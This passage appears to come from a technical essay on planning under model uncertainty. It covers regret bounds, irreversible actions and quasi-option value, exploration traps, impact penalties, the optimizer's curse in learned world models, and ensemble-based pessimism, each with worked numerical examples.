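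An approximate family can still be useful in a short task. If it adds 0.01 of regret per step and learning from scratch adds √*T* in total over *T* steps, the approximate family has lower total regret for the first 10,000 steps. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of a pole on a cart. They fitted a five-parameter family to data from five related systems and compared it with learning all 20 entries of *A* and *B*. The small family had much lower regret at first but higher in the long run. They suggest that an agent could switch to the full model once it has enough data, but they did not test this.

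### Why these problems are forgiving

Most of these algorithms start with a controller that already keeps the system stable, or with a model accurate enough to derive one. Suppose instead that *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and actions carry no penalty. The agent knows *a* but believes *b* is 4, so it uses *L* = 0.5. The state then grows by half at each step and is more than 3,000 times as large after 20 steps. The agent would soon learn that it was wrong, but the regret bounds would not cover the losses it had already incurred.

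The loss is also smooth, so small errors add little to it. Near the best rule, a 1% error adds a hundredth as much loss as a 10% error. If the loss were proportional to the error, the same balance between noise and learning would give regret of order *T*^(2/3), as in the bound of Dean and colleagues.

Finally, feedback corrects the effects of exploration. In the first example, the optimal rule leaves 38% of a deviation after one step and less than 1% after five. A bad push therefore worsens performance for a few steps, after which the agent has the information and is almost back where it would have been. The regret bounds rely on this kind of recovery, so they don't cover environments in which a single exploratory action can be fatal.

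## Actions that cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if it permanently removes states or choices that would otherwise have been available to the agent. Reinforcement learning researchers call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one by following a suitable policy. A trap is a group of states that the agent can enter but not leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of the field assumes ergodic environments, where an agent can recover from every mistake.

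An action can be irreversible even if the agent could physically reverse it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a steel mill beside a lake. Its owners could later turn it into a bowling alley, but if that could never be worth the cost, a planner should treat the mill as permanent. Even restoring the earlier state may not fully undo an action. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a computer program can fully undo a change only if it has a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

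Best-guess planning relies on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. On the smooth road, the best-guess driver could use the second junction to make up for a bad first press. An agent may learn just as much from an irreversible mistake, but it has no later decision in which to use what it learned.

### One decision, three planners

Suppose an action earns 10 if model A is true and loses 30 if model B is true. The agent gives A a probability of 0.7, and not acting earns nothing. Before deciding, the agent can run a test that reveals which model is true, but running it subtracts 1 from the payoff.

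A best-guess planner assumes that the most probable model, A, is true and expects to earn 10. Because it treats A as certain, it skips the test and acts at once, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. The cautious planner calculates this expected value first and does not act, so it gets 0. The dual planner runs the test and acts only if A is true. After subtracting 1 for the test, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

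If the possible loss is 20 instead of 30, the expected value of acting at once rises to 1. The cautious planner then acts at once too, even though testing first still has an expected value of 6. It accounts for the possible loss because it averages over models, but it puts no value on keeping the choice open. With these probabilities, testing first is better than acting at once whenever the loss is more than about 3.3, but the cautious planner acts without testing whenever the loss is less than about 23.3, so it is reckless when the loss is between those two values.

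Suppose the loss under B is again 30, but the results are spread over ten months, so the action earns 1 a month under A and loses 3 a month under B. The agent can stop at any time, and after the first month it knows which model is true. Under B it stops after losing 3, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, slightly more than testing first.

| Planner | Loss of 30, irreversible | Loss of 20, irreversible | Loss of 3 a month, can stop |
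|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess | acts, −2 | acts, 1 | acts, 6.1 |
| Cautious | refuses, 0 | acts, 1 | refuses, 0 |
| Dual | tests, 6 | tests, 6 | acts, 6.1 |

The best-guess planner has the same mistaken level of confidence in the first and last columns. It does as well as the dual planner when it can stop, but does worse by 8 when it can't.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out this part of the problem for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, begin with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated something probabilistic as certain. They then ask when a planner should develop land if nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

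Their central idea is quasi-option value, a form of option value that measures the benefit of learning before making an irreversible choice. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes it as

QOV = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0)

The zeros mean the planner does not act now. *V*ˡ(0) is the value of waiting if the planner expects to learn more before deciding, and *V*ᵖ(0) is the value of waiting if it expects to learn nothing more. Suppose that in the example with a loss of 20, the planner will find out for free next month whether A is true, and it loses nothing by waiting. If it then acts only when A is true, it earns 7 on average. Without the answer, its best later choice would be to act, for an expected value of 1. The quasi-option value is therefore 7 − 1 = 6.

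Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what it learns. Learning adds nothing to the value of acting now, since the planner will have no choice left to make. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use these two facts to prove that, when the choice is all or nothing, a planner that replaces uncertain benefits with their averages is biased towards developing too soon. In their model, a decision without learning depends only on the average benefit, so best-guess planning with the mean gives the same answer as cautious planning, and both leave out the quasi-option value.

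Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the correction with a partly hypothetical case, a remote mountain area in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the area leads to a cheaper kind of corn. Later benefits average $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development, so a planner that compares averages expects to develop the area eventually. The option value is still $0.33 billion, so immediate development is worthwhile only if its present benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

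The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Even when all three hold, starting now may be better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. If the planner waits one period, it learns which payoff is true, but all costs and benefits shrink by a factor β. It then invests only in the good case, so waiting is worth β × ½ × 3 = 1.5β. The planner should wait if β is greater than two thirds. Only 0.5β of the 1.5β is quasi-option value, the average saving from not paying for a failure. The other β is what the planner would get by starting one period late without learning anything.

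An irreversible action can therefore still be worth taking when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct an earlier paper by A. Myrick Freeman that confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had already written that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that the planner should then weigh those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

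The result is also less general when the planner can choose how much to do. Henry's irreversibility effect is the rule that a planner who expects more information should commit less today. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the rule holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails if the planner strongly enough prefers to spread consumption evenly over time. People seem to follow the rule at least roughly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report that their laboratory subjects' choices strongly supported it.

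### When acting is the only test

The land planner learns by waiting, whatever it does with the land. An oil company, however, has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and agree with Freeman that it strengthens the case for some development. They doubt that it is typical of environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is often about the value of what would be lost. For example, a biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest.

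If an agent can test its models only by acting, the usefulness of the test depends on how small an action it can take. In the example with models A and B, the action is all or nothing, so without the separate test the dual planner could not learn in time and would do exactly what the cautious planner does.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study tests of adjustable size. In their model, the planner is more likely to learn the value of a natural resource if it develops a larger share of it now. Suppose that developing a share *d* reveals the answer with probability *d*. Preserving the whole resource would cost 0.1 now and later bring either a gain of 1 or a loss of more than 1, with equal probability. If learning were impossible, the planner would develop everything. If it can learn, its expected value is

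−0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.5*d*(1 − *d*)

The first term is what the planner loses now by preserving part of the resource. The second is what it gains from that part if it discovers that the part is valuable. The best choice is *d* = 0.6, so the planner destroys 60% of the resource to find out whether to keep the other 40%. A smaller test would leave more to save but would be less likely to reveal that the remainder was worth saving.

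The planner may also have to choose when to learn. In *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions*, Salmi, Laiho and Murto (2019) study irreversible actions that produce information gradually. Acting earlier brings information faster, but waiting lets the planner choose an action with better information.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Inaction can also close off options. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider a lake polluted with nutrients. Stopping the pollution may not bring the trout back, because another species may have taken their place. They call a period critical if failing to act during it means that acting later could never be worthwhile.

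Suppose a lake will die unless a town treats its sewage both this year and next, at a cost of 2 each year. There is a 30% chance that the lake is worth 10, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The town will know which by next year. A timid planner compares the average value of 3 with the total cost of 4 and does nothing, so the lake dies. A planner that expects to learn pays 2 now and pays again only if the lake is valuable, for an expected value of −2 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 0.4. Option value favours immediate action here because treating the sewage this year keeps open the choice to save the lake.

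The direction is less clear if the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, because a planner that does nothing this year can still use some of next year's information. Fisher and Hanemann expect that controlling pollution would usually keep more useful options open, but they leave the question to case studies. Their planner also doesn't do dual planning, because it expects to learn but assumes that its actions don't affect what it learns.

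### Exploring where there are traps

An agent in an unknown environment doesn't know in advance which actions are irreversible. Cohen and colleagues prove that exploring thoroughly to find out is itself dangerous.

In this setting, an agent must be ready for any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with most of the weight on the near future. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its policy's value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability one.

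This is much weaker than requiring low regret, because it compares the agent only with the best that any policy could still do. An agent in a trap where every reward is zero counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem is that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause or witness the event or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognizable kind of situation in which some fixed routine would cause the event with at least a set minimum probability. The event can be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, since an agent with any real power over the world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

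The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which the paper calls No Heaven. The agent's value must not get arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent can't receive nearly perfect rewards forever.

The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it repeatedly comes to the edge of a cliff but never jumps. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that jumping leads to perfect rewards forever. Because the agent never jumps, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, a value of 1 is available every time it stands at the edge, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.

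Jumping once, or even a thousand times, isn't enough either, because there is always a possible world in which the rewards begin with the next jump. The same reasoning extends, one step at a time, to routines of any length. The agent must therefore carry out every computable routine infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

If a routine destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. It approaches zero as the attempts continue, so the agent is eventually destroyed unless it stops getting opportunities to run the routine.

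A similar but weaker theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall has to vanish only on average over time. These include Thompson sampling agents, which repeatedly draw a model at random from the posterior and act for a while as if it were true. The theorem covers only dangers that the agent keeps meeting in a positive share of all time steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

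The theorem proves something weaker than "destroyed or incapacitated" suggests. If someone builds a fence along the only cliff, jumping becomes inaccessible, but the agent has lost little. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction could become inaccessible for reasons that don't amount to real incapacity. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the agent will survive, which could be longer than anyone plans to use it.

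The proof relies most on requiring the agent to do well in every computable world, including worlds where jumping off a cliff is rewarded. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it and so could never settle the question. An agent can avoid the cliff by ruling out such worlds in advance, but it is then relying on prior knowledge.

A dual planner can stop exploring without ruling anything out. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying the second action at the first step, and continuing only if it gives 1, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability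 that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. The agent will miss the higher reward if that arrives later, so such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

The dual planner's safety still depends on its prior. In the example with models A and B, testing loses 1 but prevents a loss of 30 if B is true, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of B is above 1/30. A dual planner that wrongly puts this probability at 2% will act without testing, just like the best-guess planner.

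Sometimes no planner can do well on its own. An agent might face two identical levers, one that supplies a reward forever and one that destroys the agent. If nothing else distinguishes the levers, the agent must either accept a 50% chance of destruction or go without the reward. Better planning can't improve these odds, but someone who knows the levers could label them. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a trusted mentor, and other designs avoid actions that look bad under even one plausible model.

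### Measuring lost options

To calculate option value, you have to forecast what the agent will learn. A simpler approach is to penalize the agent according to how many options an action removes. Relative reachability does this by comparing the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as doing nothing. For example, a robot in a house with ten rooms and one vase can reach twenty states, since it can be in any room with the vase whole or broken. Moving to another room removes none of these states, but breaking the vase removes ten.

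Counting states treats trivial and important losses alike. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various goals. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, adapt it for an agent that is unsure what its owner wants:

Impact(*s*, *a*) = E[ max( *Q*ᵣ(*s*, ∅) − *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*), 0 ) ]

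Here *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can still expect under the goal *r* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. E averages over the goals the owner might have. Replacing negative differences with zero means only losses count.

Suppose a robot is redecorating a room, and its owner is equally likely to want the walls painted permanently blue or permanently white. The right colour is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Moving the furniture has an impact of 0, because the robot can still paint the walls either colour. Painting them blue leaves the plan's value at 10 if the owner wants blue but reduces it to 0 if the owner wants white, so the average impact is 5.

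The penalty's effect also depends on where it enters the calculation. Turner and colleagues subtract it from the reward, so it counts against every plan that includes painting. If the penalty is large enough, the robot never moves the furniture. Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract it only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot starts the job and stops just before painting, when it can ask the owner which colour to use.

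The same formula could average over world models instead of goals, but it would have two weaknesses. Doing nothing has an impact of zero by definition, so the penalty gives the town no reason to save its lake. The agent also has to calculate *Q*ᵣ with its own world model. If that model wrongly predicts that the blue paint will wash off, painting seems to remove no options, so the penalty is zero in a case where the robot needs it.

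## How searching for the best plan selects the model's errors

If a robot wrongly predicts that blue paint will wash off, the error does harm only if the robot chooses to paint. But the error also makes painting look better than it is, so the robot is more likely to choose it. A planner that picks the highest estimate from a long list therefore tends to pick a plan whose value it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

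Suppose all plans are worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one averages about 0.85 with three plans, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. The plan with the highest estimate is still worth 0, so searching more plans only increases how much the planner overestimates its choice, on average.

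Differences in the plans' true values reduce the curse but don't remove it. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The planner picks the best plan 73% of the time but still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. With true values two standard deviations apart, it picks the best plan 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21.

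### When shrinkage removes the bias

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, often called shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what such plans are usually worth. If true values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and an estimate's error has variance *s*², then

adjusted value = μ + [τ² / (τ² + *s*²)] (estimate − μ)

The adjusted value is the posterior mean of the plan's value. The planner chooses using only the estimates, which the adjusted values already take into account, so the choice adds no information about the plans' values. On average, the chosen plan is worth its adjusted value, however many plans the planner compared.

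If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the planner's expectations but doesn't change its choice. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change. Suppose μ = 0 and τ² = 1. A plan with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an adjusted value of 0.6. A second plan with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an adjusted value of 1.6, so the planner should prefer the second plan.

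The bias disappears only if the prior and the error variances are right. A planner that assumes plans vary more than they do will shrink its estimates too little. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study this problem at Meta, which tests product changes on users and launches the ones that seem to work best. Their method adapts the shrinkage to each experiment and reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and on real experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used for both selection and evaluation.

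A cautious planner with a correct posterior needs no separate adjustment for the errors that search selects, because its estimates of each plan's value are already posterior means. A best-guess planner lacks this protection because it estimates those values from a single model.

### Searching inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a world model, usually a neural network, that predicts rewards as well as states. To plan with it, an agent proposes many action sequences and predicts the result of each sequence one step at a time, using each predicted state as the input for the next step. Researchers call each imagined sequence a rollout. The agent carries out the first few actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then usually plans again from the state it reaches.

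Errors compound along a rollout. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the error in total predicted reward. If every step adds an equally large error to the predicted state, and earlier errors neither grow nor fade, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the length of a rollout can then roughly quadruple the error, even though each one-step prediction is as accurate as before.

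The errors are also larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 90 plans stay close to the training data, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another ten lead into unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 1. If all 100 plans are actually worth 0, the highest estimate will be about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The search will choose an unfamiliar plan about 99% of the time.

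The caterpillar in the earlier example, by contrast, never visited the bush because the bush's average value didn't justify the trip. A single network also assigns a value to every unfamiliar plan, but among thousands of such plans, it will greatly overestimate some. A point estimate can therefore make an agent timid about one unknown option and bold when it has many to choose from.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. It proves that if an agent can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, any model that ranks them differently from reality is exploitable, apart from trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. The theorem doesn't show that the policy the planner chooses is among those misranked, or that the loss is large. The paper also derives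 a planning horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation, with a set tolerance, can't occur.

### Measurements in current world models

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. They reset the simulator to the same state before testing each plan so they could compare predicted and actual results. The planner started with random action sequences and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the predicted distance from a subgoal, measured in the model's internal representation. Over 720 states, the first ten adjustments reduced the average actual distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had continued to fall. The gap between the actual and predicted distances nearly doubled during the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

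They also tested whether the model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 states, they carried out eight plans from each of three sources.

| Source of plans | Rank correlation, predicted and actual distance | Model picks the best of eight | Actual distance for its pick | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
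| Network trained on recorded behaviour | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A random pick from eight plans would be the best one 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were useless for choosing among plans from a long search. They were still informative for plans that resembled the training data. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their order, so a model can rank plans correctly even when its predictions are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore used a second network to propose plans and the world model only to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals gave an actual distance of 20.2, which was better than any length of search they tested.

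*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that, after a wide search, the top-scoring plan succeeded about as often as one picked at random from the final candidates. Frequent replanning helped because it let the planner start again from the state it had actually reached.

A larger search can also help where the model is accurate. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested three world models in four environments. Near the training data, planners failed because they never sampled the right action. Farther from the data, they chose the actions that the model overrated most, and a larger search made this worse.

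Many failures on standard tests have little to do with the world model's accuracy. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026), Yin, Xie and colleagues kept the models, the scoring and the number of rollouts fixed, and changed only how the planner sampled actions. The usual planner samples every small movement independently, although the training data contain mostly smooth movements. Holding each sampled action for several steps reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable with the same models. Some of those may still have involved overrated plans, because Yin and colleagues count those as search errors too.

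More powerful optimization doesn't always increase the bias in predicted reward. In a simulated navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with planners that only sample. When planning ten steps ahead, all of them overestimated their reward by about 2 units. The paper attributed this to a value estimate that is optimistic by design, and found no evidence that its main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

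A world model that is accurate on average can still make errors that matter. In tests of three families of world models on 26 Atari games, *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) found that errors in predicted return were concentrated at moments when the player scores or the game ends. The predicted images often look normal at those moments.

A language model can also serve as the simulator, for example by predicting how a website will respond. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) describes a shopping task in which an agent had to buy a particular kind of women's shorts. The simulated shop reported success on all eight attempts, while the real program reported eight failures. The error didn't affect training, because the learning rule compares attempts and all eight had the same score. Such errors can do more harm in planning. According to *Self-Simulation as Knowledge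 Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier studies found that language models choose much better actions when given the true outcomes, but that planning with a prompted world model can do worse than planning without simulation.

### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

The standard repairs date from 2018 to 2020. PETS, a planning method from 2018, uses an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights, often each on a different resample of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. The planner runs each action sequence through different networks and averages the predicted rewards. If five networks had independent errors, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.45, and the best of a hundred worthless plans would look worth 1.1 instead of 2.5. In practice, the networks make many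 of the same errors because they learn from the same data, so averaging helps less.

MBPO, from 2019, limits how far errors can compound. It starts its rollouts from recorded states and stops them after a few steps.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are designed for agents that must learn from a fixed data set, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. These agents can't test a surprising prediction. MOPO therefore lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

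*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* is the predicted reward, *u* measures uncertainty, usually by how much the networks disagree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five networks predict rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for a familiar plan, and 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 12 against 10. But its predictions have a standard deviation of about 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the familiar plan. With λ = 1, the scores become 6.3 and 9.4, and the planner chooses the familiar plan. With λ below about 0.4, it would still choose the unfamiliar one. MOReL instead ends a rollout in a heavily penalized state once the disagreement passes a threshold.

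Researchers still use parts of these methods. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains seven networks and keeps the best five, as MOPO does. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar penalty to robot policies that learn from generated video, giving less weight to segments that appear hallucinated.

Newer methods score higher than MOPO. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) report average scores on twelve data sets of simulated walking and running. MOPO scores 70.3, and VIPO, a newer conservative method, scores 83.6. Their method, NEUBAY, scores 80.1 without any penalty.

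NEUBAY trains 100 networks and uses one of them throughout each rollout. The rollout continues, often for hundreds of steps, until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The policy is an approximate dual planner because it remembers what has happened so far and can learn to adapt to whichever network is in use, and later to the real environment.

Long rollouts can reduce overestimation because they give less weight to the estimate of all later reward that the agent adds at the end. This estimate is especially prone to being too high. If future rewards count for 1% less with each step, the estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 250. The table shows how NEUBAY's average score on the twelve data sets changes with its settings.

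| Setting changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 57.4 |
| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement | 22.5 |

A small penalty made little difference on average, but adding a penalty raised the score on one data set from 54 to 106. On maze tasks with narrow data and rare rewards, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best conservative method based on a learned model reached 64.9. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but isn't possible for an agent that has only fixed data.

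Other tasks need far fewer networks. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ensembles of one, three, five and seven networks on four tasks. A single network did worse than the three larger ensembles, which performed about equally well.

A single dynamics network can be enough if the agent controls overestimation elsewhere. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it. Its average score on five simulated movement tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the level of an older algorithm. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as the model in a leading planner that often benefits from search. The main problem was the estimate of later reward at the end of each three-step rollout. MR.Q computed this estimate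 for the actions of a separate policy network, while the data came from actions chosen by search. Chang and colleagues kept the single dynamics network but trained ten networks to estimate later reward and used the lowest estimate. With a few smaller changes, this raised the score to 1.54. Using two estimates instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63.

### When the networks are wrong together

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if the networks make different mistakes. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested an ensemble of three networks that predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. Disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps.

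When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement among the networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%. During training, the block had moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. The networks had learned to ignore the block's earlier motion, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't solve this, because none of its networks would use that evidence. Comparing each prediction with what happened did reveal the change, but only after the robot had acted.

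Long rollouts can also hide errors by returning to familiar states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. If the familiar states were rewarding, the model overestimated the return. Khan and Šiljak didn't see this drift in their model. Disagreement kept growing during long rollouts but no longer showed which predictions were worst.

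*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) gives an example from a single training run in a driving simulator. The model's imagined futures gradually lost information about an obstacle, and the ensemble's disagreement was no better than chance at detecting it. Without extra information from the simulator, the planner never avoided the obstacle.

### When trying a plan corrects the estimate

If the agent can keep interacting with the world, choosing an overrated plan produces data that correct the overestimate. Suppose plans A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 3, but the agent estimates them at 3, 6 and 7, and one trial reveals a plan's true value. The agent tries C and gets 3, then tries B and gets 4. It then stays with B forever and never tries A, because it still believes A is worth 3. With fixed data and no trials, it would choose C, the worst of the three.

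Overestimates therefore lead the agent to explore, while underestimates can persist. The optimistic LQR method of Bartos and colleagues deliberately makes poorly known actions look better so the agent tries them. Search can also encourage exploration without such a bonus. Chang and colleagues found that the actions chosen by search changed much more during training than those of the policy network, so they removed the random noise that MR.Q had used for exploration. Putting it back slightly lowered performance.

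Robotics researchers have used policies that exploit a model's errors to correct the model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp and lift a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used the recorded data to correct the model.

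An agent can also look for its model's errors directly. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were scarce. They then had agents carry out the plans that gave the strongest readings on three warning signals, one of which was how much repeated predictions varied. This method adapted the model to a new environment with as few as 50 real trajectories.

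None of this helps if training never returns to the real world. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some robot policies trained inside a video model learned nonsensical actions that earned high predicted reward. Their scores rose in the model while their real success rate fell.

Even when an agent can test its plans, each overestimate may lead to a bad trial, such as the humanoid's failed grasp. In the example, the search would choose plan C first because its estimate was the most inflated. If C had destroyed the robot, the agent could not have tried another plan.

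## Planning with many models: pessimism, optimism and asking for help

An agent that keeps several plausible models needs a rule for choosing an action when they disagree. The cautious planner averages the models' predictions. Other planners use the most favourable model, the least favourable one or one drawn at random, so agents with the same belief can act differently.

### One belief, five planners

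A courier earns 5 a day on the usual road and is considering a shortcut over a mountain pass. The pass has a 50% chance of being paved, which would let the courier earn 8 a day, and a 30% chance of being rough, which would reduce earnings to 4 a day. It also has a 20% chance of being partly washed away, in which case a trip would wreck the van and cost 30. One trip reveals which is true.

A best-guess courier assumes the most probable model, a paved pass, and takes the shortcut. An optimistic courier plans with the plausible model that has the best outcome, which is also the paved pass. A courier using posterior sampling draws one model each morning according to its probability and acts as if it were true. A pessimistic courier plans for the worst plausible model and stays on the road. A courier who is a dual planner, or Bayes-adaptive in reinforcement learning terms, also considers what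 they would learn from the first trip.

The table gives average earnings over ten days. In one version, the company repairs a wrecked van overnight. In the other, the courier loses the van and earns nothing afterwards.

| Courier | Planning work | First day | Ten days, with repairs | Ten days, without repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess | one plan | pass | 57.7 | 48.7 |
| Optimistic | one plan per model | pass | 57.7 | 48.7 |
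| Sampling | one draw and one plan | pass, with 50% probability | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| Pessimistic | one plan, checked against every model | road | 50 | 50 |
| Bayes-adaptive | every sequence of actions and results | pass with repairs, road without | 57.7 | 50 |

The first trip over the pass earns 5.8 less, on average, than a day on the road. With repairs, the trip is worthwhile because knowing the better route adds 13.5 over the remaining nine days. It isn't worthwhile without repairs, when that knowledge adds only 4.5. Only the Bayes-adaptive courier's first action depends on whether there are repairs.

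The best-guess and optimistic couriers agree only because the most probable model is also the most favourable. If the pass had a 45% chance of being rough and a 35% chance of being paved, the best-guess courier would stay on the road and never learn more about the pass. The optimistic courier would still try the pass and, with repairs, earn about 3 more over the ten days.

### Optimism and random draws

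Optimism works well when mistakes do little harm, because an optimistic agent either gets the good outcome it predicted or learns that its prediction was wrong. Designers often make an agent optimistic by adding an exploration bonus, as in the LQR method of Bartos and colleagues.

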